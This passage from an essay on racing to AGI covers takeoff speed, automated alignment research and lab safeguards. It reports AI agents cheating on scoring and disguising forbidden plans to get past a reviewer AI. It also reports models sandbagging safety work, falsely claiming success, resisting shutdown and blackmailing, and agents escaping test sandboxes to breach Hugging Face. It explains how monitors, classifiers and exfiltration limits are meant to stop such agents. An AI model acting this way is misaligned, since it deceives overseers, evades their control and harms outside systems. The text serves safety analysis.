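In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier survey, the one in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also objected that the report looked mainly for full automation and overlooked that research could speed up substantially before then. A developer racing to build AGI that waited for an AI able to replace every researcher would get the warning too late.

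In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes two things a fourfold gain could mean. One is that someone writes code four times as fast. The other, a larger gain, is that Anthropic would be equally happy if AI disappeared and its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. He thought the larger gain very unlikely.

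By OpenAI's own measurements, its agents became what it calls an "automated research intern" in September 2026. They complete some research tasks that take people days, but people still choose the research priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. This need for human help matters more to the length of takeoff than the success rate does, because if an agent has to wait for a busy person several times a day, that person's availability limits how fast the work gets done.

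### Fast and slow forecasts

The fastest forecasts mostly extrapolate recent trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Amodei says only that AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help, according to The Straits Times.

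Others expect to wait somewhat longer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. He also pointed out that OpenAI's revenue growth, a slower indicator, would not reach the level he associates with AGI until the early 2030s. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study that METR published, said that if trends held, AI agents might take less than a decade to match humans at research projects lasting months.

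Sceptics of rapid acceleration have recently had to raise their estimates. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But sceptics who were wrong about a twofold speedup could still be right about a tenfold one, which would require AI to take over work that people still do.

These dates are also for the start of takeoff or the arrival of full automation, but a developer racing to build AGI first needs to know how long the dangerous period lasts. A takeoff that began in 2032 could be over in three months, while one that began in 2027 could take three years.

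### A calculation of the time available

Suppose, for illustration, that 24 months of progress at the ordinary pace separate the first clear warning from dangerous systems, and that safety researchers need 18 months at that pace to prepare. If the pace stayed the same, they would finish with six months to spare.

If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, dangerous systems arrive after 24 ÷ 4 = 6 months, and the safety research takes 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 months. But some safety work can't go faster, such as installing secure hardware, hiring and vetting staff, and outside audits. If this work takes one month after the research, the safety measures are ready after 5.5 months, about two weeks before the dangerous systems arrive. If it takes three months, they are ready after 7.5 months, six weeks too late.

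The table shows how much time is left for the work that can't go faster at other speeds.

| Speed of both kinds of research | Months until dangerous systems | Months of safety research | Months left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 2× | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4× | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research is therefore not enough, because the spare time still shrinks. At ten times the ordinary pace, an audit would have to fit into about 18 days. Starting the slow work before takeoff helps a great deal. If the secure hardware were already installed and the auditors already knew the company, the racer in the example might need one month instead of three.

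The example makes three assumptions that favour the racer. The first is that AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. If AI only doubled the speed of safety research, that research alone would take nine months, three months more than the racer has. Whether AI can do good alignment research at all is a separate question.

The example also assumes that the racer notices the warning immediately, which Anthropic's listing documents give reason to doubt. In October, Anthropic warned in them that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that it had missed one this way in the past. If the racer noticed three months late, it would have three months left for 4.5 months of research.

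Finally, the speed in the example is constant, but in a real takeoff it would probably rise. Suppose progress runs at twice the ordinary pace for three months, then at four times for three more, then at eight times. The whole stretch takes nearly seven months, slightly longer than in the example, but the last six months' worth of ordinary progress takes only about three weeks, which is when researchers could study the systems most like the dangerous ones.

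Researchers have measured only one quantity in this calculation, the speed of capabilities research, and they measured it at one company and mainly on tasks with clear answers. Nobody has measured how much progress separates the first warning from danger, how much safety research is necessary, how much AI speeds up that research, or how long the remaining work takes. People can therefore agree on METR's finding and still disagree about whether there is enough time.

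Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough for alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. His reasons are that a misaligned system may hide its faults, so researchers don't find out quickly when they have failed, and that developers will probably have to stop several times and redo training runs. If safety work needs 120 months at the ordinary pace of research and dangerous AI is 24 months away at that pace, speeding up both equally still leaves the safety work unfinished when dangerous AI arrives. If alignment needs only a few months of ordinary research, the same calculation leaves more than a year and a half to spare at the ordinary pace.

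### Does reaching AGI sooner make takeoff slower?

Racers can try to influence the speed of takeoff. In 2023 Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come early and for takeoff to be slow. A slow takeoff gives governments time to respond, makes gradual alignment easier, and makes capabilities less likely to suddenly outgrow the safeguards.

Reaching AGI early might help slow takeoff because the world has fewer chips now than it will have later. If developers waited ten years and then discovered how to automate research, they could immediately run automated research on a huge stock of chips, known as a compute overhang. There are also fewer leading companies early on, which may make it easier for them to agree to slow down.

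On this view, it can be worth giving up time before takeoff to get more time during it, when safety researchers can learn the most from their models. Giving up 12 months before takeoff to make takeoff four months longer would then be worthwhile.

Kokotajlo, who wants a slowdown, accepts that the overhang is real. He says that if countries agreed to stop at the edge of recursive self-improvement and the agreement later broke down, they might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In Tadepalli's formula, ten times the compute with the same labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. But once AI does the research, ten times the compute also runs ten times as many researchers, and progress becomes ten times as fast. Kokotajlo's plan therefore includes a way to destroy the chips that countries add during the agreement if the agreement fails.

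Racing also speeds up takeoff, which weakens the case for hurrying. Racers buy chips as fast as they can, which uses up the supposed advantage of starting early. They use their best models for AI research before almost anything else, and Kokotajlo complains that the companies are automating their own jobs first instead of last. A company that used more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research would have a slower takeoff with the same technology. In Gan's model, racing shortened takeoff by about three quarters.

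An early start helps safety only if developers then go slowly enough to use the time it gives them. A company that builds AGI two years early and immediately sets it to building its successor has given up those two years and may gain no safety in return.

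## Solving alignment during the race

A racer who has enough time still has to turn it into AI systems that do what people intend. The usual method is gradual alignment, also called iterative alignment. In practice it is a loop:

1. Developers train a model.
2. They look for failures, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a web page.
3. They change the training until the failures become rare, and check that the model is still useful.
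4. They use the improved model to help test and repair the next one.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, is a simple example. Developers ask a model questions whose answers they know, claim to believe a wrong answer, and count how often the model agrees. They then train it on examples in which it keeps to the correct answer, and ask new questions to see whether it has changed or only memorised the examples.

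Supporters want to do this work on frontier models, the most capable ones, because some failures appear only in capable models. A model has to be able to plan before it can deceive its testers over a long project, so researchers could once only speculate about such deception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that ideas about deceptive AI became easier to test as AI improved. Frontier models are also the best assistants for automating alignment research.

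Safety researchers need access to the best models for both reasons, but it doesn't follow that a careful company must build those models before its rivals do. Outside researchers can test a rival's model, though the company that trained it can start testing earlier, look inside the model and train the next one differently.

### Failures that appear too late

Iterative alignment assumes that developers can recover from the failures they discover. They usually can when a chatbot flatters its users. But they can't safely give a model a good opportunity to seize power to see whether it would. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, therefore argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment lacks the safe trial and error by which other sciences correct their mistakes.

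Several kinds of failure may stay hidden until a system is very capable:

- A model may behave well only because misbehaving would fail. An honest model and a patient, dishonest one then pass the same tests.
- A failure may be too rare or too minor in weak models for anyone to write a test for it.
- A failure may appear only when a model works alone for days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that studying such failures may take many long runs. If a trial takes three days instead of half an hour, researchers get one result in the time that would otherwise give them 144.
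- A sufficiently advanced model may learn to influence its own training, so that it keeps goals its developers want to remove.

Developers can prepare for some of these failures by creating them on purpose. They might train a small model to hide a goal, then see whether their tests reveal it. Tests that miss the planted goal are clearly inadequate, but even tests that find it may miss a goal that arose naturally, because the researchers who planted the goal knew roughly what to look for.

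### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, with AI doing much of the work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the goal as building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. AI would help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Automated tools would search models' behaviour and inner workings for problems, and the team would train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

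OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the target.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, which then had about 25 members. They say it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them adds that nobody had defined the promise, so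 it could have meant equal shares of computing power each year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

The promise would have mattered less over time anyway, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's 20 percent would become 2 percent.

Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". As Kahn describes it, this meant more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe.

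We can't tell from this whether the plan would have worked, because OpenAI hardly tried it. But the episode is a warning that a company with products to launch can underfund safety work whose benefits come only years later. Some of the people involved continued the work elsewhere. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) lists among the researchers who left OpenAI, is one of the three authors of Anthropic's 2026 test of automated alignment research.

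### Carlsmith's case for using AI

Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of delegating safety work to AI in *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI. In the other, they help people make AI safe, which lets people safely use more capable systems to improve safety further. The aim is for safety to keep up with capabilities, or for people to hold capabilities back when it can't. If alignment is hard and AI speeds up only capabilities research, human safety researchers will soon be too slow and too few.

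Besides alignment research, his proposal would use AI to protect computers against rogue AI, forecast risks, and help rivals negotiate and verify an agreement to slow down.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" where AI can transform safety work but, given the precautions people have taken, can't disempower humanity. A developer that can slow down only once may gain the most by doing it at this stage. Before then, AI could do less with the extra time, and afterward people would have to trust AI systems that could disempower humanity not to do it.

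Carlsmith doesn't endorse racing, though this sounds like a plan for racers. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink and promises to stop at the last second, and that slowing down earlier might give everyone useful practice. He is also unsure whether the sweet spot exists or whether anyone could stay in it for long, especially in a fast takeoff.

Carlsmith wants to build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could solve the whole problem by themselves, they could also build such a researcher and have it help with the rest. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone. The argument seems sound, but it only compares the difficulty of two routes, and both could take longer than a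 race allows.

Carlsmith quotes critics who say that relying on AI to solve alignment has an "ordering error", because the AI must be aligned before people can safely rely on it. How serious this is depends on how much AI can do before it becomes dangerous. AI would probably take over alignment work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least trust.

### AI runs well-specified experiments

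To begin with, people choose a failure and a way to measure it, and AI looks for a fix. This works if the measurement tracks what people care about and the AI improves the model's behaviour rather than just raising the score. Researchers can check by running tests the AI never sees and reading its code.

Chen and colleagues tried this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the following steps:

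1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it.
3. It trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. It sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

Another AI read the code before each training run. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

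The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method closed. If a model behaved well in 40 percent of cases and training raised this to 70 percent, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero.

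The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures. In every case, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. When an AI auditor tried to provoke the failures in conversation, the trained models did better on almost all of them. Variety in the tests seems to matter, because the gains didn't carry over when agents had only one test to improve on.

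Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

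The contest between the agents and the people wasn't even, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was. The agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the people never saw how their ideas performed. The best of 150 noisy results also tends to look better than it is. The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. One person working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

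The agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But they weren't especially original, since 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy built on the same published approach.

A racer will eventually need AI models to align stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this too. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to align. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

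This is impressive for so little data. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. That is reassuring about these agents, but they didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

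### AI proposes the research

Once AI is responsible for deciding what to investigate, it has to ask useful questions, choose evidence that could answer them and notice when an approach has failed. No automatic score can measure how well it does this, so experts have to read the research and judge it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each paper, an agent received the central research question, six days, $3,000 for AI use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

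The two results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but engineering problems were not the reason. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

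The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the second question, but it ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left.

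Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The core team discloses that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have released better ones since. The results are therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in 2027.

Comparing the two studies is more informative because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model beat the best ideas of experienced researchers when it had a score to improve, but produced poor research when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. The setups also differed in other ways, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference in results.

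Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that speeding up AI development may not require open-ended research of this kind. If it doesn't but alignment does, AI could speed up capabilities research well before it could speed up alignment research, which would be a problem for a racer. This is one of the practical worries that Carlsmith raises.

### AI takes over from human researchers

Eventually, AI would choose the research, do it and assess whether the next model is safe. People might still supervise, much as a funding body reviews the work it pays for. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point when people no longer play a meaningful role in the safety or quality of the research. People could keep such a role even after an AI matches the best human experts.

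Each generation of AI then judges whether the next is safe. The first has to be trustworthy and at least as good a judge as the people it replaces. After that, every safety assessment has to be right, or someone has to notice the mistake in time. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors were independent, all of the first ten would be right about 60 percent of the time.

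Nobody has a complete way to check research produced by an AI. People can examine the research or the AI itself, for example by studying the AI's inner workings and its behaviour on tasks they can grade. The less they understand the research, the more they must rely on what they know about the AI.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Researchers could ask an AI to continue projects whose results came out after its training. They could give non-experts AI help with problems that experts can grade, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers for another to find. These checks all measure how AI performs on problems where somebody already knows the answer.

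The idea is already controversial. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reported in late November 2026 that critics were accusing Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI, and that Amodei had replied at length. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic has no plan. Letting AI do alignment research is a much smaller step than handing over power, but it could lead to that if people gradually lost the ability to understand and correct the research.

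### Why a good score says little about other failures

Chen and colleagues could automate their search because researchers already had tests for the ten failures. Anthropic announced the results as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic also says in the announcement that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

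Alignment is harder to verify than a mathematical proof because there is no program that can check the claim that a model will never turn against its users. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, and that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so nobody has to follow the whole proof to know that it's valid.

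Alignment tests measure how a model behaves in the tested situations, which may differ from how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose training raises the share of honest answers in a deception test from 60 to 95 percent. The model may have become more honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. A model that lies only when it expects not to be caught might also score 95 percent. Hidden tests and audits help, but people still have to think of the situations to test.

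Judging many results together is harder still. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly plotting against its developers. They run ten tests. An innocent model always passes, and a plotting model has a 50 percent chance of failing each one. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is plotting falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten share a blind spot, so that a plotting model that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to one in three.

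The developers see ten passes in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI could get every individual result right and still produce a badly overconfident safety assessment because it missed a connection like this.

Carlsmith proposes starting with questions that experiments can settle, such as whether a method catches a hidden goal in a test model. Experiments help less with conceptual questions, such as which dangers to prepare for or whether an overall safety argument holds. People mostly have to think and argue about those, and they have a weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith would use automated experimental research to find better ways to supervise AI on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best alignment researchers doesn't require major conceptual advances first.

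### Convincing mistakes and deliberate sabotage

Even an AI without hidden aims can produce convincing research that is wrong. If people reward the research that convinces them, training removes only the errors they notice. AI also makes mistakes that people might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is a test.

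Current models make many errors that are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent.

People make mistakes too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until they had experimental evidence against it and a better theory. Carlsmith adds that unreliable AI research is also a problem for companies that want better models or new medicines, so they have a commercial reason to fix it. This justifies only some optimism, because a developer will notice if a faulty method for improving capabilities produces a disappointing model, but a faulty alignment method may produce a model that seems fine.

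An AI with aims of its own could also do alignment research badly on purpose while working well on capabilities. It could do this by withholding its best ideas, without fabricating any results, and people who had never seen its best work would have little to compare its output with. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, though poor performance alone doesn't prove intent.

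Developers can have another model check the AI's code and its written reasoning, as long as that reasoning stays readable. They can also practise on models that act as saboteurs. These defences are strongest when a second team can repeat the experiment, and weaker when the AI recommends an unpromising line of research, because an honest researcher might have recommended it too.

### Judging work that nobody could have done

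People can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves, but there are limits. Two ways to extend those limits are to divide a difficult judgement into smaller ones and to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would enable a large group of people without physics training to assess new work in string theory. Some of the smaller judgements may also remain hard. For example, deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another still requires good judgement about both models.

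Carlsmith replies that racers don't need to judge superhuman research at first, only research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier. If people can't do even that, they couldn't have recognised a solution from human researchers either. The reply is good, but two difficulties remain. People often know that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may not know this about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose standards the AI should meet.

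### Is there enough to study already?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the idea that companies must race ahead to do alignment research. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the book's website, they tell any executive who built AI for this purpose that the plan worked and they can stop now. They think existing models could occupy researchers for decades. Researchers still don't know exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, for example, or why models in experiments have resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail.

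Yudkowsky and Soares also object to how developers build today's models, which is to grow them with almost no understanding of what happens inside them. They consider this approach a dead end for alignment, however well it works for capabilities. According to a statement Carlsmith quotes, as of early 2024 they thought people should enhance their own intelligence before trying to align AI.

Some failures can't be studied in today's models because only more capable ones will have them, and a racer could give this as a reason to continue. But the same failures make the more capable models dangerous to build. Fear of a rival may be another reason to continue, though it has nothing to do with what alignment research needs.

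The answer closest to Carlsmith's is that AI could do those decades of research much faster. Anthropic's results give this some support. But Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a model Anthropic had already released, so developers could automate many well-specified experiments without building a more capable one. The argument for building more capable models depends on open-ended research, where the agents failed in 2026. A racer therefore has to expect the next models to be good enough to do that research and still safe enough for people to trust the results.

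## Putting safeguards in place in time

A racer can't count on alignment work to succeed, or on noticing when it has failed. Safeguards limit the damage in that case, but only if they work before the dangerous model exists. Six of them would have to be ready when takeoff begins:

1. Protected model weights. Thieves can't copy the model, and the model can't send a copy of itself elsewhere.
2. Isolated training and testing. A model under development can't reach the internet or the company's other systems, whatever it tries.
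3. Monitoring of agents. People and programs follow what agents are reasoning and doing, and stop a run that goes wrong.
4. Tests that still mean something. Developers can find out which dangerous things a model is able and inclined to do, even if it may recognise the test.
5. Outside evaluators. Someone with no stake in the release date checks the developer's conclusions.
6. Incident response. Somebody on duty can recognise a failure, has the authority to stop a run, and knows whom to warn.

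Only the tests, and perhaps the monitoring, depend on a scientific discovery. The other safeguards mostly take staff, money and time, which anyone racing to build AGI first would rather spend on getting ahead.

### How long they take to build

The most useful public timetable is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to be using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, attackers and its own models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to have made most of the security improvements it has listed for protecting its model weights and training.

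In the same document, Anthropic says its AI could plausibly fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that develop AI, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have reached most of its goals by then, but the broad security programme isn't among those it names. If both dates hold, Anthropic could finish protecting its weights some months after they become most worth stealing.

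How long isolation takes depends on how much a company wants to isolate. A company can harden a sandbox, a sealed computing environment for tests, in weeks. Moving its main research onto networks with no outside connection takes far longer. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. It moved the deadline for a first study from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security. By October it had prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon. Most of the effort had gone into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and less into physical security.

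Monitoring software can be quick to write. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company needed about a month after its July incidents to put in place a program that recognises attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Covering every agent in a company is slower, because the company first has to know where they all run.

Tests are the hardest to prepare because they depend on what the next model can do. But AI can speed up some of this work. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around its filters against biological weapons, and compared it with people competing for prizes. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the competitions ran for weeks or months. Success at this task is easy to check, as it was in the automated alignment experiments.

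A company can give outside evaluators access long before it needs their assessment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits American and British government testers with materially improving the security of its systems. Evaluators who arrive late may be unable to help. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if AI were advancing at ten times the ordinary pace, about two years of progress would happen in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to embed evaluators with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz thinks the promise has only partly survived because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

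Incident response is probably the cheapest to prepare. A company can decide in advance who may stop a training run, and practise doing it.

In the earlier example of a takeoff at four times the ordinary pace, dangerous systems arrive six months after the first clear warning. A security programme that takes a year would have to start six months before that warning. At ten times the ordinary pace, it would have to start more than nine months before. A racing company that waits for evidence of takeoff would still have time to write new monitoring software, but not to rebuild its security.

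### ASL-3, a safeguard built early

Anthropic once built a large set of safeguards before it knew it needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) not to need those protections. But it had improved on related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. The company therefore decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not it had shown that the model needed them. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May, while it was still trying to determine whether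 the model had crossed the threshold.

Putting the protections in place early was sensible because testing takes longer when a model is near a threshold, which is when a developer most wants an answer. Without them, Anthropic would have had to either hold back a finished model while it ran more tests or release it without knowing whether it needed protections.

But the three months covered only the final part of the work. Anthropic had described one of the main controls in July 2023, almost two years earlier, and outside auditors had already reviewed an initial design. A developer starting from nothing would probably take longer.

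ASL-3 has two parts. One protects against misuse, and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic sorted requests into forbidden ones, legitimate ones on related subjects, and clearly harmless ones. It generated examples of each kind and trained separate AI models, called classifiers, to tell them apart. The classifiers read the user's request and Claude's answer, and block the dangerous ones.

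Making a weapon takes many steps, so the classifiers don't have to stop every leak. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the protections. It paid outsiders to look for them and planned to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery.

The other part protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval. A less common control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and no more than 50 gigabytes could leave each day, a thief who had broken in would need 40 days to get everything out, and the defenders would have that long to notice. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.

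Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard did not cover threats from the targeted state programmes mentioned earlier or from employees with access to the weights. About 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

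ASL-3 also dealt with a danger people had discussed for years, and Anthropic could specify the threshold in advance. The 2026 failures involved models that were still being tested or trained, often with their usual safeguards turned off.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. According to its technical report on the incident, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking skill, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

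On 5 July, after the agents' activity made a shared software service unavailable, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the service down, made repairs over two days and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised the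 alarm two days later.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. An outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no connection. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real, but it also considers the models reckless.

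The third case was smaller. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, whose task was to look up information about a blogger, found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic stop failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports how long it took to notice the incident.

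| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Developer responded | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach by OpenAI agents | 8 July | 19 July, after 11 days | 20 July, after 12 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April | Late July, after about three months | New controls in place by 31 August | 30 July |
| OpenAI's training incident | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | Run stopped by hand about 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | By 25 September |

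The 11-day figure is generous to OpenAI because it counts from the final escape. OpenAI contained its agents 23 days after the alarm of 27 June and about eight weeks after the sightings in late May. People had seen parts of the problem, but the leaders of incident response didn't understand what the agents' messages meant.

By September, noticing incidents was no longer the slow part. Three incidents of different kinds can't establish a trend, but they suggest that alarms are easier to fix than the decisions people make after an alarm.

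Models can take unsanctioned actions even when their internet access isn't accidental. In July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in hacking tests and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a better than even chance of producing at least one such action, and companies run tests like these thousands of times. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because hacking tests reward persistence and Anthropic had supplied Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, without its usual cyber safeguards.

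### Repairs

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI spent two weeks after the July break-in hardening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and expanding its monitoring. It stopped some of its training during that time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also set a rule that a suspicious process must stop unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

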